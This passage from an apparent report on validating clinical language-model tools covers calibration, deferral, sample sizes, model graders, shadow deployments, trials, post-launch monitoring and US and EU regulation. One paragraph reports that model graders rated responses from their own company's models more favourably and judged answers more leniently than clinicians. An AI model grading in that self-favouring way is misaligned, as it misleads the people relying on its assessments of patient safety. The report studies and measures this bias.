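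Every accepted patient had the more common cancer, so the 98.9% figure doesn't show how the model performs on the other cancer. Over all 181 patients, the model was no more accurate than a rule that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms. A study should include a simple comparison like this, because the hospital may not need a language model.

Testers can create incomplete cases by deleting text, but a clinician has to check them. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations and then audited 33 of the shortened prompts. The cut fell mid-word in 24. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that did not call for caution. Without an audit, the study would have counted some reasonable answers as failures.

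The test cases must also be new to the model, or the test will partly measure memory. The hospital's own unpublished records from after the model's training cut-off are the safest choice. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to give the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the training and the test data, which helps readers spot possible overlap.

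If only older cases are available, a tester can alter a fact that changes the answer, such as the patient's kidney function in a dosing question. A model that still gives the original dose has either memorised the case or overlooked the change. The hospital should also make sure the vendor can't train on the test cases, because the cases may then be useless for testing the next version.

### Score the measures together

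Calibration, selective error rate, coverage and missed deferrals each leave out something that matters. The agent tested by Qiu and colleagues misdiagnosed 88 of the 551 acute cases. At 50% coverage, it answered about 275 cases and got three wrong, a selective error rate of 1.1%. It deferred the rest to clinicians, including the other 85 it had misdiagnosed and about 190 it had diagnosed correctly. The selective error rate does not measure how much work those 190 cases would create for clinicians.

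The hospital should calculate the same measures for each important patient group and report the number of cases used for each. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used an earlier version of the GPT-4o tool. They found harmful advice in 7.8% of all records but in none for patients aged 60 and over. The paper gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the older group, but that group had only 14 patients, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

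### Work out how many cases the study needs

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of answers contain serious errors, the hospital needs 598 answered cases with no serious errors, by the binomial calculation used earlier for thresholds. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Deferred cases don't count towards these totals, so at 60% coverage the hospital needs about 1,000 cases for the 0.5% limit and 5,000 for the 0.1% limit. The number of answered cases also varies by chance, and a sample of 1,040 cases gives the hospital a 95% chance of getting at least 598 answers.

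A study that allows no errors will often fail a good system. Suppose the true rate of serious errors is 0.1%, five times better than required. The system still has a 45% chance of making at least one serious error in 598 answers. A larger study can allow an error or two:

| Serious errors allowed | Answered cases needed | Total cases at 60% coverage | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
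| 0 | 598 | 1,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 1,580 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 2,100 | 87% |

The hospital has to choose a row before the study starts, because extending the study after an error gives the system a second chance to pass.

To show that the rate of missed deferrals is under 5%, the hospital needs 59 cases that the system should refuse, with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Limits are harder to verify within a patient group. To show a serious error rate under 0.5% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital would need nearly 10,000 consecutive cases if the system answers 60% of them. It could instead collect extra cases from that group, accept a looser limit for it (149 answered cases without a serious error are enough for 2%), or send all of the group's cases to the pharmacist.

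Small calibration sets limit the accuracy a hospital can certify. With 300 calibration cases and 50% coverage, the method used by Qiu and colleagues accepts 150 cases. Their statistical bound allows three errors among those 150 for a 95% accuracy target, but none for a 98% target. When the researchers raised the target to 98%, the procedure sent every case to clinicians in 85.5% of splits on the acute cases and in 88.5% on a second set of abdominal cases.

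### Run cases more than once

A single run can miss an error that the system makes only some of the time. In one of the abdominal cases, the agent saw the same ultrasound findings in all five runs. It wrongly diagnosed biliary colic in the first run and correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis in the other four. The evidence was sufficient, so the first run got a high score and the system would have accepted the wrong diagnosis. If a case produces an error in 10% of runs, there is a 90% chance that one run will miss it and a 59% chance that all five runs will.

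Repeated runs are not a substitute for new cases. With m runs of each of n cases, and a correlation ρ between the errors of two runs on the same case, the data are worth about

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

single runs on separate cases. If ρ is 0.8, five runs of 200 cases are worth about 238 cases, not 1,000. The hospital should therefore count cases towards the 598 and use the extra runs to measure how much the answers vary. If the live system takes the consensus of five runs, those five runs make one answer.

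A consensus across runs can correct unstable answers, but it can't make up for a weak model. Qiu and colleagues also tested the agent on difficult cases from nine groups of specialties. Even in the half of cases where the five runs agreed most, only 63% of the diagnoses were right. The agent was wrong in all five runs on 31 of 225 cases, and in 23 of those it gave five different diagnoses.

### Check a model that grades answers

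Grading free-text answers takes a lot of clinicians' time, so many studies have a second language model do it. The grader also makes mistakes, which the study has to measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that in 13 studies, agreement rates between model graders and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. A grader can have a high agreement rate without catching any errors. If 95% of answers are right, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the experts 95% of the time.

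Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for the grader's errors using answers that people have also graded. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the grader passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. Then

true accuracy = (share passed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If grading passes 95% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.95) and fails 70% of wrong ones (q₀ = 0.70), a system with a measured accuracy of 88.5% has a true accuracy of 90%, and a system with a measured accuracy of 69% has a true accuracy of 60%. The uncorrected scores therefore understate the gap between the two systems, showing 19.5 percentage points instead of 30.

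The correction adds its own uncertainty. Suppose clinicians grade 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate q₁ and q₀. Even with unlimited machine-graded cases, the 90% estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the clinicians instead graded 200 answers chosen at random, the margin would be about four points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader is more precise than human grades alone, and a hospital should do this calculation before using one.

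Serious errors need even more care. If a grader catches 80% of them, finding none in 598 answers only shows that the true rate is below about 0.63%. The hospital would need 748 answers to show that it is below 0.5%. Clinicians could instead grade all 598 answers themselves in about 50 hours, at five minutes per answer, which is a reasonable amount of time because the rate of serious errors is the most important number in the study.

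Model graders can also be too lenient. Afrasyab had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash grade their own and one another's responses to the shortened messages. In a sample of 50 responses, the four models judged 66% to 84% appropriately cautious, while two independent clinicians judged 52% and 70% appropriately cautious. Because the clinicians differed by 18 percentage points, a study needs more than one clinician grader.

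The graders also tended to rate models from their own company more favourably, even after Afrasyab adjusted for each grader's overall leniency. The advantage for GPT-5.5 was about ten points, enough to change which model seemed safest. The sample is small, but using a grader from another company is an easy precaution.

A hospital can test a grader by giving it answers with known errors, from trivial to life-threatening, as *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests. The test should involve clinicians. Qiu and colleagues used the same small model as agent, scorer and grader, and compared its grades with those of a larger model. The grades agreed on 99.5% of the acute cases, but this comparison can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

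### Move from past cases to live care

Validation starts with past cases because they are quick to collect and testing on them puts no patient at risk. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choices with clinicians' in 493 past admissions. The model's choices followed the study's prescribing rules more often, but the study did not measure patient outcomes, so it is unknown whether the model's choices would have been better for patients.

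Next, the study should test the threshold at other sites and on cases from later dates, because it may not transfer. Qiu and colleagues drew their acute and abdominal cases largely from the same hospital database, yet a single run per case passed their certification in 98% of splits on the acute cases and in only 17.5% on the abdominal ones. Each new site should therefore repeat the calibration with its own cases.

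In a shadow deployment, the system runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care. This can expose problems that tests on past data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model (not a language model) that predicts a blocked kidney in infants. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in shadow deployment. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further shadow periods.

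A shadow study should record calibration, missing data, delays and how often the system is used on patients it was not built for, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*. It should also last long enough to show changes over time. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital ran a model in the background for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, and reported its performance monthly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is still no standard method for this phase, so the hospital has to write its own rules. These should cover what to do if the system, whose output is hidden from clinicians, detects a danger they have missed.

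Clinicians' decisions are a poor reference standard for testing whether a system could improve on them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two Nigerian clinics in which on-site physicians examined and treated the same patients as the health workers. The physicians then judged the health workers' plans from before and after a language model's feedback, without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

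Clinicians and patients don't see the system during a shadow deployment, so the study can't measure how clinicians respond to it, and a system designed to ask patients questions can't do so. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software (2026)* suggests a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance. For the antibiotic system, the hospital might start with two wards and stop after the first serious error that reaches a patient.

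### Test the effect on patients

Only a controlled trial can show whether a tool improves patients' outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the GPT-4o tool, which checked the officer's notes during the visit and offered advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure with the tool was 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

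The result shows why good process measures are not enough. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had studied an almost identical tool over 39,849 visits in the same clinic network and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with it. Any effect on patients' recovery was too small for the later trial to detect.

The trial did not measure the model's uncertainty. The tool marked its feedback green, yellow or red according to how serious a problem it had found, not how likely the feedback was to be correct. The trial's outcomes did not include calibration or missed deferrals. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If each alert had carried a confidence score, the researchers could have tested whether those 42 had lower scores than the rest. A review of red alerts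 also could not show how often the tool displayed green when the care was dangerous.

Trials are also too small to rule out rare harms. There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths with the tool and 17 without it, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US.

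### Keep checking after launch

After launch, clinicians should grade a random sample of answered cases every month. Suppose they grade 100, the usual error rate is 2%, and six or more errors trigger an investigation. While the error rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once every five years. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of an investigation is 38% each month, so detecting the rise takes between two and three months on average. A cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses from month to month, usually detects a lasting rise of this size sooner. The clinicians should also review some deferred cases to check whether the deferral threshold is still sensible.

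Sampling is too slow to detect a change in very rare errors, so the hospital also needs an easy way for staff to report them. Ong and colleagues note that clinicians may report problems late or not at all, so voluntary reports alone are not enough.

Software can detect some signs of drift without anyone grading the answers. It can track the system's coverage, the spread of its confidence scores, the share of records with missing results and the mix of patients. With 1,000 cases a week, a change in coverage from 60% to 65% is more than chance would normally produce. This shows that something has changed, but not whether the answers are worse. Answers can also get worse without any change in these measures. For example, after a change in dosing guidelines, the system might give outdated doses with the same confidence as before. Ong and colleagues say that long text outputs still need human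 reviewers, which makes drift hard to detect automatically.

A new model version from the vendor needs its own validation. The hospital should keep the old version running while it takes these steps:

1. Run both versions on the same stored cases and have clinicians grade every answer that differs in a way that matters.
2. Refit the score correction and the threshold on recent calibration cases.
3. Test the new configuration once on fresh cases against the original pass marks.
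4. Run it in shadow deployment before switching over.

Hospitals should agree with the vendor on how long the old version will remain available. If the vendor withdraws it before the new one has passed validation, the safe course is to send every case to the pharmacist.

### Report the uncertainty

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist of 19 main items for papers on language models in healthcare, and several of the items concern uncertainty. Researchers should state whether the model's output is a probability, a category or text. In studies of classification or forecasting, they should explain how they determined any probabilities and chose the thresholds. For generated text, they should include measures of quality such as consistency. In studies in clinical settings, they should explain how the system handles poor or missing input, where this applies. The discussion section should cover statistical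 uncertainty.

No item in the checklist mentions calibration or abstention by name, so a paper on free-text dosing advice could follow every item without reporting how often the system was confidently wrong or how many cases it refused. Gallifant and colleagues describe the checklist as minimum recommendations, not as a tool for judging a study's quality. A hospital should also require studies to report calibration, coverage, selective error rate and missed deferrals, with the number of cases behind each figure.

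## What regulators ask for

No US or EU regulatory text sets a numerical standard for calibration. The texts call for evidence that a system is accurate enough for its purpose, and a few mention confidence scores or deferral. They range from laws, which a company can lose the right to sell a product for breaking, to discussion papers, which are not binding.

The table covers the main texts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's lawmakers and the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines.

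| Text | Covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Drugs and medical devices | Law |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Medical devices | Law |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, including some medical devices | Law, with duties that start on different dates |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support, January 2026 | Which software for clinicians counts as a device | Guidance |
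| ICH M15 | Computer models in drug development | International guideline |
| EMA and FDA principles, January 2026 | AI in the development and manufacture of drugs | Voluntary principles |
| FDA guidance on AI in drug submissions, January 2025 | AI output that supports a decision about a drug | Draft |
| EU Annex 22, July 2025 | AI in medicine factories | Draft |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Generative AI in medical devices | Request for comments |

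FDA guidance describes how the agency currently reads the law, and a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law itself.

### Drug submissions

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It sets out seven steps for a sponsor, the company that submits the evidence:

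1. State the question that the model's output will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is what the model does and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

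Model risk combines two judgements. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives no formula for combining them.

In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The model's output alone would determine who stays, so its influence is high. A wrong decision could leave someone at home during a reaction, so the consequence is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

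Calibration matters a great deal in this example. Suppose the sponsor uses the model to send home 1,000 participants whose predicted risk averages 0.5%. The sponsor would expect five reactions outside hospital. If the true risk averages 2%, about 20 would be expected, even if the model ranks the participants perfectly. A physician who examined each participant and could overrule the model would reduce its influence, but only with information that the model lacked or had used badly.

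In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that the uncertainty in a model's output can be hard to interpret, explain or quantify. It asks sponsors to report performance with confidence intervals, explain any calibration of the model, and compare its predictions with observed data not used to develop it. The sponsor proposes criteria for how good the results must be, which depend on the model risk. If the model is found inadequate in the last step, the sponsor can rely less on it by adding other evidence, collect more data, add safeguards, change the model, or abandon that use.

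An early meeting with the agency matters because the criteria are negotiable. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* reports that the FDA wants sponsors to approach it early and agree on suitable credibility activities. Without that agreement, a sponsor might spend a year showing that its model's calibration error is below 0.05 and then learn that the reviewers wanted a limit on missed high-risk patients.

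The draft excludes drug discovery, so it does not cover an agent that ranks compounds for synthesis, such as MAGI, even if its confidence scores are poor. The draft also excludes uses that only make a company more efficient, such as allocating resources or drafting a submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This exclusion would usually cover a forecast that helps a company decide which trial to fund, but it would not cover extracting patients' treatment histories for a study, because an error there can change the study's result.

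In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. In short, they call for:

- human-centred design
- a risk-based approach
- adherence to standards
- a clear context of use
- expertise from several disciplines
- data governance and documentation
- sound model design and development
- performance assessment in proportion to risk
- management over the whole life cycle
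- clear information for users and patients

Under the ten principles, the information for users should cover the model's performance and limitations. This is the closest any of the principles comes to requiring an uncertainty estimate. The principles are short and general, and a company could follow all of them without measuring calibration.

ICH M15, released for consultation in November 2024, is a guideline on model-informed drug development. Pharmacologists have submitted population pharmacokinetic models to regulators for decades. Like the FDA's draft, the guideline starts from a question and a context of use, and rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. It also rates how far the modelling departs from what regulators usually expect, for example by replacing a trial. The company writes an analysis plan with technical criteria, then evaluates the model against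 them.

M15 is the more useful text for a pharmacokinetic model that an agent has built. Suppose a company wants to use such a model, instead of a separate trial, to support a lower dose for patients with kidney disease. Influence and consequence are both high, so reviewers would look closely at how the model handles kidney function, which PKGPT left out of its tobramycin model. They could examine the equations and the fit just as they would for a human modeller's work. But M15 has no specific provision for an agent that picks different equations on different runs, so the company would have to decide for itself whether to report the spread between runs.

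### Medicine factories

The regulatory text that deals most directly with confidence scores is a draft annex on artificial intelligence (Annex 22) to the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, which inspectors use. The European Commission published the draft in July 2025. It covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A typical case would be a camera system that decides whether a filled vial contains particles.

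Under the draft, testers should record the model's confidence score for each result, where applicable. The model should have a threshold so that it classifies an item only when suitable. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the system abstain by reporting the result as "undecided". The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria before testing, and the model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

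The draft does not define "very low", specify how closely scores should match observed accuracy, or limit how many results may be undecided. The last omission matters because a threshold can lower the selective error rate just by sending difficult vials to manual inspection. A manufacturer should therefore report the share of undecided results along with the error rate, and compare the whole process, including manual inspection, with the old one.

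The draft says manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. It also rules out models that keep learning during use and models that can give different outputs for identical inputs. In non-critical work, such as drafting a training document, manufacturers may use a language model if a qualified person is responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

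The EMA has been reconsidering the draft in 2026, so the exclusion may change. One reasonable argument for it is that a factory needs repeatable decisions, and language models can vary even with the randomness setting at zero. But the exclusion is based on the type of model rather than its measured errors. It would rule out a language model with a well-tested threshold, but could allow a frozen image classifier with badly miscalibrated scores if the classifier met the manufacturer's own criteria. Excluding language models also means the EMA doesn't have to decide what evidence would make one acceptable, a question that regulators of patient care have had to face.

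### Software that advises clinicians

The FDA can ask for evidence about software only if the software is a medical device. US law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from that category. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support the professional's decision and let them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Tools for patients cannot qualify, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

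The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. It now gives some leeway to software that offers a single recommendation, whereas it had earlier looked for a list of options. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to make that flexibility permanent. A single answer is quicker to read, but a list with probabilities would show the clinician when a dangerous disease is still possible.

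The exclusion does not depend on calibration. A tool could give every recommendation 99% confidence and stay outside device regulation if it also showed the guideline and patient data behind each one. The exclusion rests on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice a mistake. That may hold for a dose calculated from a visible creatinine result. It is less likely to hold when the model's questions left out a symptom, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA recommended telling the clinician about missing, corrupted or unexpected input data, which would help with a missing or corrupted creatinine result but not with a symptom the questions left out.

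### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA has so far only requested comments on how to regulate generative AI that does count as a device. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, it asked how to assess risk, test devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and does not set out what evidence the FDA expects in future applications. Comments closed on 19 October.

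Formal rules could take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from individual clearances. The same may happen again, in which case developers would learn more from a clearance such as UpDoc's than from the new discussion paper.

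The number of FDA-authorised devices that use generative AI is disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices but states that none appears to use generative AI. UpDoc appears to be an exception, but the FDA's published documents on its clearance do not mention the language model.

#### Two axes of risk

The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), which gives the fullest published account of the grid, lists four levels of independence:

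- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for heart-disease risk
- information that directs an action, such as advice to go to an emergency department
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, and it has campaigned for some of the paper's ideas, so its opinions should be read with more caution than its description of the paper.

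The FDA's examples show that information alone can carry high risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even though the patient still gives the injection. Among autonomous actions, prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. The FDA pays special attention to long conversations because one that starts with general information can end with instructions.

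As Covington notes, this grid closely resembles the one in the drug draft. Neither grid has an axis for the probability that the output is wrong. The grid is meant to determine how much evidence a device needs, and that evidence has to establish the probability. This logic is sound, since Chow's rule also bases the required probability of a correct answer on how serious an error would be. But Covington finds that the paper doesn't specify what evidence each region of the grid requires, or how the regions relate to the three existing risk classes for devices.

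#### Ten things to test

The FDA compares its approach to premarket testing with how physicians train and qualify. According to the agency's press release, a device would first go through non-clinical benchmarking, then clinical confirmation. Benchmarking would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a sponsor would choose based on the device's purpose and risk.

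| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Too little or too much escalation, false reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
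| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight and kidney function, units, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suitability for the reader, pressure, overreliance |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Dialects, literacy levels, demographic groups |
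| Agents | Multi-step work | Tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

Putting calibration under safety means that a model could fail for being sure of an outdated guideline even if its overall accuracy was high. Counting needless refusals as failures prevents a device from passing the safety tests by deferring every difficult case. Several of the other elements cover problems that no confidence score would reveal, such as a missing follow-up question or a creatinine value in the wrong unit.

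The paper sets no numerical standard for calibration. A sponsor could test for "false confidence" either by measuring calibration or by awarding points for suitable caveats, as HealthBench does. But a device that attached the same warning to every answer might score well on caveats even though its warnings didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A sponsor that wants to show that its uncertainty estimates are useful should report both calibration and discrimination.

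Sponsors would choose their methods, scoring rubrics and acceptance criteria before testing, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The experts who judge the answers would have to be independent of the sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics reports that the same requirement would apply to a language model used as a judge, which suggests that the FDA is open to automated grading. Independence removes the incentive to be lenient, but the device and the judge could still share errors learned from similar training data, so clinicians would still need to grade a sample.

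#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in a clinic. The paper therefore describes five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs
2. shadow deployment
3. conversations with trained actors who play patients
4. clinicians' judgement of real cases
5. a prospective clinical study, in some cases a randomised trial

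The FDA does not expect a prospective study of every device, but only some of the methods can test a system that decides when to ask questions. Old records contain answers only to the questions a clinician asked, so a device that asks a different question gets no answer. The third method uses actors, who can answer such questions. The tester also knows exactly what the actor was holding back, so this method is well suited to measuring missed questions and missed deferrals. But actors follow scripts, and a set of scripts will not contain rare cases in their natural proportions, so calibration measured on actors may not carry over to real patients.

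When a question has no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. This sets a standard for accuracy but not for confidence. If the median clinician is right 70% of the time, a device that is equally accurate could pass while stating 95% confidence in every answer. The FDA also asks how large such studies should be, since they may not fit the usual statistical designs.

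#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The most contested question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it is sold if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the company would repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift under the proposed monitoring.

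In 2024, Innolitics proposed to an FDA committee that companies provide less premarket evidence in exchange for more monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the model on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. It also argues that heavy premarket requirements can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The first argument is right about drift, since a study completed in March cannot detect the effect of a model update in June.

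The argument is weaker for rare, serious errors that are present from the start. Suppose a device gives 10,000 answers a month and 40 of them (0.4%) contain a serious error. If clinicians review 100 answers a month, they will take two and a half months on average to find the first serious error, and by then the device will have made about 100. Reviewing 1,000 answers a month would cut those figures to about a week and ten errors. A premarket test on 3,000 cases would very probably have revealed the problem before the device was used on patients. Whether the trade protects patients therefore depends on how much the company reviews, how quickly it must act and who can order it to stop, which the paper leaves open.

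#### Models that someone else controls

Many device makers will build on a model from another company, which can change it at any time. A change could leave the device's confidence score poorly calibrated, or remove the token probabilities on which the score depends. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. One possible tool is a predetermined change control plan, in which the agency approves in advance certain kinds of change and the tests each must pass.

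The paper also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, training data, known failures in healthcare, subgroup results and commitments to give notice of updates. This notice may be the most valuable part for calibration, because device makers need time to refit their scores and thresholds. Device makers would still need to test the device itself, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

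### What the comments ask for

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Commenters disagreed about who has to prove that a device is safe, how precise the rules should be and how much risk patients add.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, the Chamber argues, two companies could describe similar products differently and reviewers would have no common standard. The Chamber also worries that if a small change in wording moved a device into a region with much heavier requirements, companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk. It wants the grid to guide how much evidence is required, but not to become a second system of device classes.

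It also argues against the idea of "competency" and in favor of testing each specific task to show where the system is reliable, where it is not and what uncertainty remains. Calibration results support this view. GPT-4.1's confidence scores distinguished correct from incorrect answers well in cardiology but not at all in speech-language pathology, and a single certificate of competence would have hidden that difference. Separate scores for the ten elements could hide it too, unless sponsors also break down the calibration score by specialty and question type.

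The Chamber opposes treating a tool as riskier just because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that gathers points for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The FDA is concerned that patients are less able to check an output. Both points are valid, because the consequence of an error depends on what happens next, and readers without expertise tend to trust models too much, as Steyvers and colleagues found. When a patient adjusts a dose alone, nobody else can catch an error before it causes harm. The FDA's caution seems justified for tools that prompt such changes, and the Chamber's own medication example supports it.

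Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the technology companies that make these devices to answer for their safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Developers do have the best access to the model, its versions and its raw scores. But a threshold that works on one group of patients can fail on another, so a developer cannot validate it for a hospital without that hospital's cases. A workable division of responsibility might have the developer supply a calibrated score and the tools to check it, and the hospital supply cases and report errors.

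Similar divisions appeared in 2025, before the discussion paper, when the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in real use. According to MedTech Dive, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers were responsible for that reporting, and device companies opposed new universal requirements. The companies' position is hard to reconcile with the proposal to reduce testing before sale in return for more monitoring, because the FDA could not be sure of getting that monitoring unless it were compulsory.

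Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA can regulate a device that does a physician's work. In the US, states license physicians while the FDA regulates products. The discussion paper deliberately leaves open whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing powers or need a new law. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends to use the exercise to inform future guidance.

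### Duties and dates in the EU

The EU has binding rules, although some of the most relevant ones do not apply yet. Under the Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and an outside body has to assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. As in the FDA's grid, the class depends on the consequence of an error and not on how likely one is.

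The regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and to perform in line with its intended purpose. It contains no rule about confidence scores, so makers don't have to offer one. But a maker that claims "90% confidence" as part of the device's performance should expect to need evidence for the claim.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Its requirements come closer to the subject of uncertainty:

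- The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the purpose.
- The instructions must state the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it.
- The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- A hospital that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

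The Act refers to "probabilistic thresholds" but gives no values and names no measure of calibration, so a provider could choose accuracy alone. However, overseers would find it hard to interpret a confidence score without knowing how often answers with that score are right, so a provider has good reason to include calibration in the instructions. Technical standards under the Act may eventually make such expectations more specific.

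The dates when duties take effect depend on the type of system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Duties for | Date in the Act as adopted in 2024 | Latest date in the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
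| AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A month later the Commission also proposed changes to the device rules so that most high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and device law would set the details. Manufacturers should therefore plan from the current consolidated text of both laws rather than a timetable published in 2024.

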